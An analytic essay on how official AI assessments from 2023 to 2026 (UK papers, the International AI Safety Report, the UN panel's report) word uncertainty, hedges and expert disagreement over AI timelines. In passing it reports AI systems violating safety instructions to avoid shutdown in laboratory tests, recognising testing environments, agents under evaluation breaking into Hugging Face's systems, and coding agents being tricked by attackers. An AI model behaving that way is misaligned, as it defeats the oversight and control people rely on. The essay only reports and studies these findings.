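# How official AI assessments word uncertainty and expert disagreement, from the UK papers of 2023 to the UN panel of 2026

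## What are these reports, and who decided their wording?

Since 2023, governments have received three sets of official assessments of what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do and might later be able to do. In October 2023, the UK government published a discussion paper with annexes (the UK papers). In 2024, an international team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio issued the first instalment of the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a series now in its second full edition. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations General Assembly, released a preliminary report (the UN report).

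All three deal with questions on which specialists disagree and the evidence is thin: how soon far more capable systems will arrive, whether people could lose control of them, and how much current systems help people who want to do harm. None of them makes policy, but what a government takes from them depends a good deal on their wording. "Experts disagree" and "the risk is growing" can prompt different responses even when both are based on the same studies, so it helps to know who chose the words and who had the power to change them.

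Most of the texts also had to be ready for a particular international meeting.

| Date | Text | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | UK papers | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | Safety Report, interim 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| January 2025 | Safety Report, 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| October and November 2025 | Two Key Updates to the Safety Report | (between editions) |
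| February 2026 | Safety Report, 2026 | India AI Impact Summit |
| July 2026 | UN report | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva |

### The UK papers

The main paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, came out on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park. Annex A covers the future risks of frontier AI. Annex B covers generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) up to 2025. The government added a third annex, with scenarios for 2030, in April 2025. The government's web page for the papers gives their purpose as informing discussion at the summit, but lists no author for any of them.

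Eight outside experts reviewed the main paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*: Alexander Babuta, Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. According to its acknowledgements, they "only provided comments for consideration", and the paper represents neither their views nor "a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). The government therefore had the final say on the text but declined to adopt it as its own. The introduction is slightly at odds with this, because it sets out a government view on at least one point. It states that "The UK government believes more research into AI risk is needed" and offers the paper as the explanation.

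In the same introduction, the drafters acknowledge "significant uncertainty" about capabilities and risks, and mention experts who think some of the risks are overstated. They then write that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks". They also call the paper "the start of a conversation". If a reader finds more evidence for a danger than against it in the main paper, that is partly because of this choice of scope. For some judgements of likelihood, the UK papers use the probability yardstick, a British intelligence scale that ties words such as "unlikely" to ranges of percentages.

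The main paper covers frontier AI, which its introduction defines as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 this meant mainly large language models, which learn to predict the next word and which powered products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition excluded powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Because the standard moves with the best available model, the same sentence about frontier AI refers to very different systems in 2023 and 2026.

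### The Safety Report

The second body of writing came out of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that the countries there agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the state of the science, and that the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. Bengio, a professor in Montréal, had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

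The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* gave the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for the first two publications and "final decision-making authority" (section 4), with an Expert Advisory Panel to give advice. The reports had to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. They were scheduled for the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The interim edition appeared on time, and the full one appeared a few weeks late, on 29 January 2025.

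When the UK government announced these principles, it cited the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but for the Safety Report they only nominate advisers, who can press for softer or stronger wording but have no veto. The list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* describes a body that advises the Chair on content and whose members will afterwards "share and promote the findings" in their own countries.

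The first full edition drew on about 100 experts. On its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government denies any "industry or government influence over the content", but also says the review brought valuable input from industry leaders. Both statements can be true only if "influence" means control. According to the page, the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it where needed, so outsiders could shape the text to the extent that they persuaded the writers.

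Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe their procedure more fully in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 30 people wrote the edition, under two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads. Outside subject specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which build the systems under assessment. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the advisory panel. The printed list includes China, India and the UK but not the United States.

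The edition describes who decided the wording in two ways. According to "About this Report", the writing team, led by the Chair, "jointly had full discretion over its content". According to the disclaimer, the Chair has ultimate responsibility. In most cases this difference will not have affected the wording, but if the Chair and the team had disagreed over a sentence, the original rules would have favoured the Chair.

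The Safety Report's main subject is general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do, or that developers can adapt to do, a wide variety of tasks. This category is broader than frontier AI and includes modest chatbots. The 2026 edition, however, concentrates on the most capable general-purpose systems and on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. If a warning about one of those subjects is missing from the 2026 edition, that reflects the change in scope, and the writers may still hold the same view.

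Handling disagreement was part of the plan from the start. The UK government's page for the interim 2024 edition describes an approach that includes different views, with the text highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". In that edition's foreword (UK government, 2024), the Chair wrote of "considerable uncertainty" over how advanced AI might affect life and work. The main paper's drafters had conceded uncertainty and then turned to the evidence for risks, whereas the interim edition's writers committed to reporting dissent as one of their findings.

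Key Updates are short reports on the most important developments between full editions, introduced because annual editions soon proved too slow. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, Bengio (2025) wrote that significant changes in AI can occur within months and sometimes weeks. That first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) calls the November update the second of two since the January 2025 edition. No further update appears to have followed the 2026 edition by early December 2026.

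### The UN report

Minkara (2026) traces the UN Panel to an advisory body of the UN Secretary-General, which spent nearly a year studying gaps in the international discussion of AI and concluded that the discussion needed a scientific basis. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states committed to creating a panel, and the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members to three-year terms. They come from all five UN regional groups, and the United States and China have two members each.

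Governments thus voted on who would write the report, but not on its contents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) "exercised full discretion over the inclusion of the content" (disclaimer). Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government in this work. Three United Nations University staff members helped draft and edit the report. According to a note at the end of the report, they answer to the Panel for the substance and language of what they write, rather than to the UN officials who coordinate its secretariat.

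The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. In between, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The planning phase alone of the Safety Report's 2026 edition took longer, running from February to July 2025. The short schedule limited checking. The Panel's account of its process includes no outside review before publication, and it describes the preliminary report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". The report is 58 pages long, including nine of references. Its web page offers the full text in English and French and the executive summary in the six official UN languages. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

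Unlike the UK drafters, the Panel includes disagreement in its description of its task, which is "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements" while staying relevant to policy without prescribing it ("About this Report"). In the executive summary, it also undertakes to evaluate data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Both promises are hard to keep in a text of this length. In a section on evidence gaps (4.1), the Panel lists matters on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as the effect of AI on whole economies. The report has no corresponding section on disputes between experts, which are different from gaps in the evidence, so readers have to look for the disputes in the body of the report.

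The resolution also limits the Panel to non-military matters. Section 4.2 applies this limit to military uses of AI, to lethal autonomous weapons, and to risks from the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where these concern the military domain. The Panel's silence on a military danger therefore does not mean that its members think the danger is small.

Since July the Panel has issued at least two thematic briefs, shorter papers on single subjects, which the resolution also provides for. The press release for the first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is dated 21 September. The brief concerns an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel released it as an "advance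 unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. The press release also states that the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval. The second brief, on how countries can build their capacity to use AI, is listed in the UN Innovation Network's library as UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, under the date 20 November.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, with tools and little human involvement. The idea was already in the main UK paper of 2023, which described a "scaffold", a program that prompts a language model to make a plan, carries out the plan step by step and gives the model tools such as a web browser. The paper's best-known example was an experimental program called AutoGPT. Definitions of "agent" have barely changed since, so the word is safer to compare across the reports than "frontier".

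### The evidence dilemma

Both the Safety Report and the UN report use the term "evidence dilemma" for a difficulty faced by their writers and the governments they write for. In the executive summary of the Safety Report's 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explain that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

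The UN version is shorter and mentions the risk of waiting but not the risk of acting too soon. In the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that policymakers need evidence for their decisions, but that by the time it exists "it might be too late to make them". In its press release of 1 July, the panel (2026) calls the same problem an "evidence challenge", which is perhaps more accurate than "dilemma" when only one of the two risks is mentioned. In section 2.1 of the report, the panel lists better tests and monitoring methods that could produce the evidence sooner, and concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable".

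If the reports' writers word a risk firmly enough for a minister to act on it, they may go beyond what the studies support, but if they keep strictly to the studies, their wording may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

### Who stands behind a sentence

The disclaimers differ in what they let a reader infer. The main UK paper has the barest one, which states that neither the government nor the reviewers hold the views in it, or at least that none of them is bound by it. The Safety Report's is almost as broad. The 2026 edition "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", any particular writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. So the person ultimately responsible for a sentence need not believe it. This makes sense because the writers' job is to report the state of other people's research, but it means that nobody can quote the Safety Report as proof of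 what Bengio thinks.

Of the three disclaimers, only the UN Panel's includes a claim that the people behind the text agree with it. The Panel's members write that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", although "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". The claim covers the report as a whole and leaves open which points any member would have struck out. If five of the 40 members objected to a sentence about losing control of AI, the disclaimer would read the same. The members also state that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations or of any government.

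In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a tension between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be believed. The UK government dealt with this in 2023 by writing its papers itself and inviting experts to comment. For the Safety Report, an expert was in charge of the writing and government nominees commented. At the UN, governments chose the experts and then left them to write. These arrangements are easier to establish than whether they account for differences in wording.

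### One scientist, three roles

Bengio took part in all three, with different power over the text each time. In 2023 he was one of eight reviewers and could only comment. As Chair of the Safety Report he had the final decision on the text, so he probably had the most influence over any one sentence there. At the UN he is one of two elected co-chairs, alongside Maria Ressa of the Philippines, and needs broad consensus among 40 members.

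Narayanan and McDermid, who reviewed the main UK paper, were also senior advisers to the Safety Report's 2026 edition. Two more of that edition's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN Panel.

The texts are also connected. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN Panel's work, and the Panel relied on that edition, which appears twice in its reference list, as numbers 10 and 21. For example, the Panel cites it as the source for its statement in section 2.1 that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". When the Safety Report and the UN report agree, the second may be repeating the first, so readers have to check the citations before counting them as two separate assessments.

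## What kinds of hedge do the reports use, and what does each commit them to?

A hedge is any wording that limits an author's commitment to a claim. "AI will increase fraud" has no hedge. "AI may increase fraud", "some experts expect more fraud" and "in one trial, AI made fraud easier" all have one, but they limit the commitment in different ways. A good way to tell hedges apart is to ask what observation would show that the sentence was wrong. A news story would be enough for some sentences, others would take a survey or an experiment, and for a few in these reports it is hard to think of any observation that would do it.

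### Seven kinds of hedge

The most familiar kind is the probability word, such as "likely" or "almost certain". The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* says that generative AI is "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" (paragraph 10). This names an event and a deadline, so anyone can check afterwards whether it happened. One surprise would not prove the forecasters wrong, since unlikely things do happen, but a run of surprises could. Suppose forecasters call ten predictions "highly likely", meaning a chance of at least 80%. One or two misses would be normal. If the predictions are independent, five or more misses would happen by bad luck only about three times in 100, and a reader could fairly conclude that the forecasters had been overconfident. Predictions about AI are mostly not independent, because one surprise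 in the pace of progress can upset several at once.

The deadline in Annex B is also imprecise. Annex B gives its horizon both as "to 2025" and as "the next 18 months" (paragraph 8), which would end in April 2025. A reader who took "by 2025" to mean the start or end of the year might score some of the forecasts differently.

Modal verbs such as "may" and "could" commit a report to much less. In paragraph 10 of Annex B, the UK government writes that "By 2026 synthetic media could comprise a large proportion of online content" (synthetic media are images, sound and video made by AI). This will still be true if the proportion turns out to be tiny, because it could have been large. To refute it, somebody would have to show that a large proportion was already impossible in October 2023, and "large" has no threshold. "Can" is usually stronger, because it describes an ability that people have already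 seen. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that large language models "can present hallucinations as facts" (section 1), and one documented case of a model fluently stating something false is enough to support that claim.

A third kind, attributed disagreement, assigns opposing views to groups of people without stating the drafters' own opinion. The UK government reports in its main paper's section on loss of control that "many experts" think the likelihood very low and that "many experts" are concerned about it. Both can be true, since "many" does not specify a proportion. Events cannot refute a sentence like this. If people lost control of an AI system tomorrow, it would still be true that many experts in 2023 had thought it improbable. A survey could refute the sentence by finding that hardly anyone held one of the two views.

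A statement that experts disagree is more informative if it includes who disagrees or why. The weakest version includes neither, as when the UK government writes in the conclusions of Annex B that "experts disagree" on whether generative AI is a stepping stone towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental tasks). That would be true even if only two experts dissented. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more specific in a footnote to section 3.3. It reports on a large forecasting exercise about AI and the American economy, in which most of the disagreement between experts remained even when they assumed the same scenario for AI progress. The Panel concludes that the dispute is about how labour markets will absorb AI rather than whether AI will advance. This claim is specific enough to check against the survey data and for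 a minister to use.

A statement about the evidence describes what researchers know and leaves open what is true. In its passage on the misuse of biology and chemistry, the UK government's main paper says it is unclear whether frontier AI adds anything to existing tools such as web search, because "studies do not yet control for this". A single study from before October 2023 comparing people using AI with people using only a search engine would show that statement to be wrong, while a later study would only make it out of date. AI could also help a great deal without any study having shown it, so the statement is not good news.

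These hedges are most useful when they specify what is missing. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* mentions very early evidence that AI may make even highly skilled workers more productive, but advises caution "until replicated" (paragraph 103), which tells the reader that replication would remove the hedge. Similarly, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains in section 4.1 that forecasts of economy-wide gains diverge because forecasters make different assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks.

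Some hedges are conditions, which begin with "if" or "provided". In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. "If this rate of improvement continues", the Panel says, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. This prediction would be wrong only if the rate continued and the agents still failed. If progress slows, the prediction doesn't apply. "Soon" is vague, but the reader can roughly estimate its meaning from the stated rate. An agent that can manage an eight-hour task needs a little over two doublings to manage a 40-hour one, which would take between nine and 16 months. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether the rate will continue, and the Panel gives no probability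 for that.

A limit of scope restricts a claim to certain places, times or circumstances. In the same executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes, "In laboratory settings, AI systems have been shown to violate their safety instructions", in order to avoid being shut down. This would be wrong if other researchers had failed to reproduce the results, or if the experimenters had misread what the systems did, but how AI systems behave outside the laboratory does not affect whether it is true. The Panel extrapolates in the next sentence, but with a modal verb, saying that similar behaviour "may pose challenges" to evaluation and oversight. "Up to" also limits scope. When the Panel reports that attackers tricked coding agents in "up to 84% of attempts" (section 2.6), a test with a success rate of 20% would not contradict it. A deadline such as "by 2025" limits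 scope too, but it makes a forecast easier to refute, because the forecast is wrong if the event has not happened by then.

The last kind of hedge appears in the executive summary of Annex A, where the UK government writes that "there is insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it is misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. (A misaligned system pursues its objective in ways its developers did not intend.) Paragraph 86 repeats the sentence almost word for word but omits misuse. The statement would be false only if evidence available in October 2023 showed that such a threat was impossible. People rarely have such evidence about a future technology, so the same wording would be true of many dangers, including some very remote ones. It is as consistent with a probability of 90% as with one in a million. It would also have been true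 to write that there was insufficient evidence to rule out that frontier AI would never pose such a threat.

The formula still contradicts the view that the threat is impossible, and it puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss it. A drafter who thought the burden lay on the other side could have used the same facts to write that "there is insufficient evidence to establish" the threat. The choice between the two wordings is a judgement about how to treat ignorance, and neither indicates how likely the threat is.

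Some sentences also combine several hedges. The "rule out" sentence contains a statement about the evidence, a condition ("if misaligned") and a modal verb ("could"). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its executive summary that AI "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings", where "may", "roughly" and "some" each make the claim harder to disprove. Sometimes a condition takes away much of the force of a strong probability word. According to paragraph 22 of Annex A, it is "almost certain" that frontier models will become more capable over the next few years, provided that their creators keep their access to data, computing power, funding and skills. The UK government is almost certain of this progress only if that access continues, and in that sentence it gives no view on whether it will.

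### The probability yardstick

Of the seven kinds of hedge, only probability words can have numbers attached to them by convention. The relevant convention is the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for the standards of British intelligence analysis. The yardstick has seven bands, each with its own term. The UK government's Annex B includes it as the last figure and uses six of the seven terms in the text.

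| Term | Probability | What Annex B applies the term to |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | (no forecast) |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models becoming more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Full automation of computer hacking by 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI speeding up fields such as quantum computing and new materials |
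| Likely or probable | 55–75% | A rise in physical risks as AI enters infrastructure |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals taking up generative AI as fast as the general population |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | The release of larger and better language models |

Some of these ranges are higher than a reader would guess. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and roughly one in three, and "realistic possibility" means nearly even odds. The gaps between the bands add up to 30 percentage points out of 100, so an analyst who thinks something has a 7% or a 52% chance has no term for it. The gaps presumably keep neighbouring terms distinct, but they mean that some estimates have to be rounded.

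The yardstick assigns probabilities only to its seven terms, not to "may", "could" or comparisons. For example, the UK government writes in Annex B that generative AI is "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones", which would be true whether the two chances were 90% and 80% or 3% and 2%.

The wording in Annex B probably follows the scale, although the annex never states this. The drafters list intelligence assessments among their sources and use the intelligence analyst's phrase "we assess that". "Realistic possibility" also appears in the same document both in a forecast and on the scale, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. It therefore seems reasonable to apply the scale's numbers to the drafters' own forecasts in Annex B, though this is an inference.

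A forecast with a number attached can still be uninformative. The UK government uses "almost certainly" ten times in Annex B, three of them for the claim that there will be threats or risks that nobody has anticipated. It is hard to see how this claim could fail, since no one has listed the anticipated threats and almost any unpleasant surprise would count. The forecast "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" expresses a weaker probability but is more informative because it concerns a much more specific event.

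### "Highly unlikely" in Annex A

In the executive summary of Annex A, the UK government follows the "insufficient evidence to rule out" sentence immediately with "many experts see this as highly unlikely". "This" is the possibility that frontier AI could pose an existential threat, defined in a note as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse.

Like Annex B, Annex A includes the yardstick, which appears after its last numbered paragraph. On that scale, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, so a reader who applied it would conclude that many experts put the chance of extinction or collapse in that range. Most people would find that alarming, but the sentence reporting the experts' view begins with "However" and is there to balance the warning before it.

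The conversion is almost certainly a mistake. The paper does not connect the yardstick to anything in its text, and this sentence reports other people's views. The yardstick standardises how analysts word their own judgements. Outside experts who talked to government officials had no reason to use it, so an expert who said "highly unlikely" in an interview could have meant one in a thousand.

In paragraph 87 of Annex A, the UK government words what is evidently the same view differently, as "a risk with very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". "Very low likelihood" is not a term on the yardstick. If it were, it would presumably belong with "remote chance", at 0–5%, whereas "highly unlikely" starts at 10%. The main paper also uses "very low" in the section on loss of control and "very unlikely" in the conclusion, and neither is on the yardstick. The government seems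 to have treated all these phrases as interchangeable, as most people would.

There is also no deadline, so even an agreed percentage would leave it unclear what the experts believed. An expert might accept a 10% chance at any time in the future but reject a 10% chance by 2030.

It is safest to apply the yardstick in Annex A only to the paper's own judgements, which do appear to use it. For example, the paper says that a few companies are "highly likely" to carry out frontier development in the near future (paragraph 49), and reading this as 80–90% does no harm. "Many experts see this as highly unlikely" should then be read as an attributed opinion, with no number attached.

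### "Almost certainly" in two papers

In the second case, the UK government writes in paragraph 5 of Annex B that generative AI "will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for unskilled attackers attempting attacks that were previously beyond them. The main paper repeats nearly the same sentence in its section on misuse, with a footnote to Annex B.

The main paper uses "almost certainly" without a probability scale, and its glossary explains 29 terms, including "alignment" and "weights", but no probability words. Someone who read only the main paper would take the phrase as ordinary emphasis. They would learn that it could mean 95–100% only if they followed the footnote and read to the end of Annex B.

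The sentence also changed between Annex B and the main paper. In the main paper, the UK government begins it with "Frontier AI" instead of "Generative AI" and drops the words about previously unattainable attacks. The first change matters because generative AI includes modest systems as well as advanced ones, while frontier AI includes only the most advanced. Paragraph 4 of Annex B associates much of the spread of generative AI with open-source models, which anyone can obtain and which, according to the annex, mostly lag behind the frontier. Some of those models lack effective safeguards. Cheap models behind the frontier could quite possibly lower the barriers for unskilled attackers while frontier models, under their developers' control, contribute rather little. Evidence for the claim in Annex B is therefore not automatically evidence for the claim in the main paper, but both claims use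 the same probability word.

The horizon disappeared too. Annex B is explicitly an assessment to 2025, whereas the main paper looks further ahead and sets no date for this sentence. It is not obvious what would refute either version. Neither paper has a measure of "barriers to entry", so a sceptic and a believer could look at the same crime figures and disagree about whether the barriers had fallen. (Whether Annex B's forecasts came true is a question for later in the report.)

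### Which reports define their words?

The report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no equivalent of the yardstick in its introduction or findings. The Panel does use probability words, writing in section 2.2, for instance, that national security considerations "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models". Without a scale, "likely" could mean anything from a little more than even odds to near certainty. More often the Panel conveys uncertainty about the future by giving a range of published estimates. In section 3.3, estimates of what AI will add to the economy over ten years run from under 1% extra productivity to between 5% and 7% extra output, and in one scenario of full automation output rises roughly tenfold. Such a range shows how far forecasters disagree, but the Panel does not say which part of it is most probable.

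"Likely" has a numerical meaning in an edition of the Safety Report only if that edition defines one. Otherwise it has its everyday meaning, and neither the British scale nor the one used by the IPCC, the climate panel, applies. When the UK government announced the principles for the series, it cited the IPCC as an example of how to run an international assessment, but this did not commit the reports to the IPCC's vocabulary.

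The IPCC's guidance sets out two scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66% and "unlikely" 0–33%, with further terms at the extremes. Confidence has five steps, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. IPCC reports put these terms in italics so that readers can tell a defined "*likely*" from a casual one. The British yardstick has no confidence scale, so "unlikely" could rest on a dozen good studies or on a hunch. Its probability ranges also differ from the IPCC's, so "likely" means one thing in Annex B and another in a climate assessment. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the British yardstick but "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so everything "very likely" is also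 "likely".

### Comparing matched statements

Counting the hedges in each report would be the obvious way to find out whether official writing about AI has become more or less cautious. Researchers have published similar counts of the uncertainty terms in IPCC climate reports. Those counts work tolerably well because the terms have definitions, the authors mark them in the text, and successive reports cover much the same subjects under broadly similar guidance. Even so, a fall in the share of "high confidence" statements could mean that the science had become less certain, or only that the authors had taken on harder questions.

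Counting hedges is an unreliable way to compare the AI reports. The UN report covers farming, schools and the survival of small languages, which the UK papers barely touch, so a difference in the number of hedges might reflect only the difference in subject. Many hedges also contain no word that a search for hedging terms would find. For example, "in laboratory settings" and "studies do not yet control for this" limit a claim as firmly as "may" does.

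The words a search finds also don't always mean what they appear to. "Unlikely" occurs six times on the UK government's web page for Annex B, but those six hits contain only three forecasts. Two are labels on the yardstick, and two belong to the same forecast about hacking, because the paragraph on cyberattacks appears twice, apparently by accident. One is part of "highly unlikely". The last is in a statement that the pace of technological development is unlikely to slow. A program that treated "unlikely" as reassuring would get that statement backwards, since it forecasts continued rapid progress. In section 2.7 of the UN report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that between 15% and 40% of certain AI-generated claims "were rated as likely to be misinformation". That "likely" is a rating from the underlying research and doesn't indicate how sure the Panel is.

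It is safer to compare matched statements, meaning sentences from different reports that address the same proposition. Comparing the hedges in two sentences makes sense only if both are about the same systems, event and period, and either both give the authors' own view or both report other people's. The "almost certainly" sentences in Annex B and the main paper are worded almost identically, but they don't match because one is about generative AI and the other about frontier AI.

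Official assessments from 2023 and 2026 both hedge about whether AI systems can tell that they are being tested. In 2023 the UK government wrote in Annex A that "Other future capabilities could include" the ability to distinguish testing from deployment (paragraph 27). In 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that "AI models may understand when they are being tested" (section 2.1). The change is considerable, although each sentence contains one modal verb, because Annex A places the ability in the future and the Panel's "may" is about models that already exist. The Panel's executive summary refers without any modal verb to the growing ability of leading systems to recognise testing environments.

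This method uses less evidence, since there are far fewer matched statements than hedges. Whoever selects the pairs can also choose, even unintentionally, those that support a favourite story. And two sentences seldom match perfectly. Annex A's is about frontier AI and the Panel's is about "AI models" in general, though the Panel is very unlikely to have meant weak ones. But a reader can inspect a pair and dispute the match, which is much harder to do with a total count of hedges.

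## How do the reports word the dispute over when far more capable AI will arrive?

The UK papers reported dates for AI that matches human ability. The first two editions of the Safety Report instead described possible speeds of progress, and the 2026 edition added four scenarios for 2030. The UN Panel arranged future developments in stages without dates. Because of these differences, only a few statements can be compared to see whether official writers expect powerful AI sooner than they did in 2023, and most of those match imperfectly.

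### Surveys and footnotes in the main UK paper

In the section of its main paper on how capabilities might improve, the UK government first presents the case for early arrival. Several leading companies believe they may build AI agents that outperform human experts at most economically valuable work this decade. In some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw "a greater than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035". Some forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research effort give the same figure. The government then reports that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect AI that generally matches human performance within twenty years, and "do not agree that it is a concern".

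One person could hold both of these views, although they sound opposed. Someone who puts the chance of human-level AI at 15% by 2035 and 30% by 2043 agrees with the median respondent, and would also say that they don't expect it within twenty years. One view is given as a probability and the other as an expectation, so a reader can't tell how far apart they are. It is also unclear who the "other researchers" are being contrasted with, since a survey's median already includes the sceptics who answered. The remark about concern raises a separate question, because someone could expect human-level AI in 40 years and worry about it now.

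The footnotes give the two sides unequal support. For the 10% figure, the government cites three surveys, published in 2018 and 2022, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents. The response rates were 20%, 20% and 17%, which implies that about 6,400 of roughly 7,800 invitations went unanswered. If people with strong views about AI were more likely to respond, the medians could be quite inaccurate. According to the footnote, the first two teams checked for such a bias and found no significant one, but could not rule out bias from factors they had not measured. In the main text, the government warns that "these surveys have been critiqued", but the footnote reports criticism of only the third.

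The footnote for "many, if not most" cites a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, one branch of AI, and a magazine article by the psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current methods. The article argues that human-level AI is not imminent. The survey could at best show what most researchers in that branch think, and an article by one person cannot show a majority view. The claim carries no warning, although it has less evidence behind it than the 10% figure.

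The government's own Annex A contains better evidence. It reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 put the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068 (paragraph 33), and most of that range falls after 2043. When a survey's median date is after 2043, at least half of its respondents think human-level AI has less than an even chance of arriving within twenty years. So "many, if not most" may well have been a fair description of opinion, even though its footnote does little to establish it.

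All these sources were also old for such a fast-moving subject. None of the surveys is later than 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4, the leading model when the paper came out, in March 2023. The paper says that recent progress had surprised forecasters and machine learning experts, but its passage on timelines ends with a reminder that many past predictions of imminent breakthroughs did not come true.

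### "2025 to 2070 to never"

The Government Office for Science did the research for Annex A between April and September 2023, with help from more than 50 experts. In paragraph 33 of the annex, the UK government reports that the experts' estimates for a first AGI "range from 2025 to 2070 to never".

A range like this gives only the earliest and latest answers. Two unusual interviewees could have supplied "2025" and "never" while the other 50 or so agreed on 2045, and the sentence would read the same. The range also rules out almost nothing as a forecast. A note makes "no claim of a statistically representative sample", but adds that the range "effectively highlights the current level of uncertainty amongst experts". The second part is too generous, because a spread of opinion in a non-random sample shows that extreme views exist but little about how common they are.

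The next sentences in the paragraph are a bit more informative because they show where the early estimates came from. Several experts at frontier laboratories considered "some form of AGI a possibility within 5-10 years", which means between 2028 and 2033, while other experts did not consider AGI possible at all. "A possibility" is still a weak claim, and "some form of" loosens what counts as AGI by an unknown amount.

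The same paragraph of the paper says that some public surveys and prediction platforms expect AGI "much sooner" than the researchers do. But the platform question cited in the footnote asks about the first "weakly general" AI system, which by its name is a lower standard. The paper had already warned in paragraph 21 that surveys use different questions and definitions, "making direct comparisons challenging".

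Annex A discusses the reasons behind people's claims more fully than the main paper does. Many of those who claim that AGI is imminent "have a commercial interest" in frontier AI (paragraph 31). Companies need investors and users, and these incentives are "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures" (paragraph 32). Neither paragraph has a footnote. The judgement about incentives is the government's own, so "highly likely" means 80–90% on the yardstick.

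Readers can reasonably discount an early date when it comes from someone who profits from it, but that is no reason to believe a late one. The people with a commercial interest also know the most. According to paragraph 16, staff at the companies may be more certain about what their next models will do, and according to paragraph 31, independent experts generally cannot examine the inner workings of the systems. The annex has no comparable passage on the motives of sceptics, who may have reputations or research programmes to protect.

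Paragraph 20 opens by calling quantitative forecasting "a limited tool." The reasons given are that forecasts depend on assumptions, often draw on a narrow pool of expertise, and may leave out regulation, public acceptance or the effect of combining several AI systems. They "often" miss in both directions. This is hard to reconcile with the main paper, published for the same summit, which gives one percentage from surveys and another from trend forecasts.

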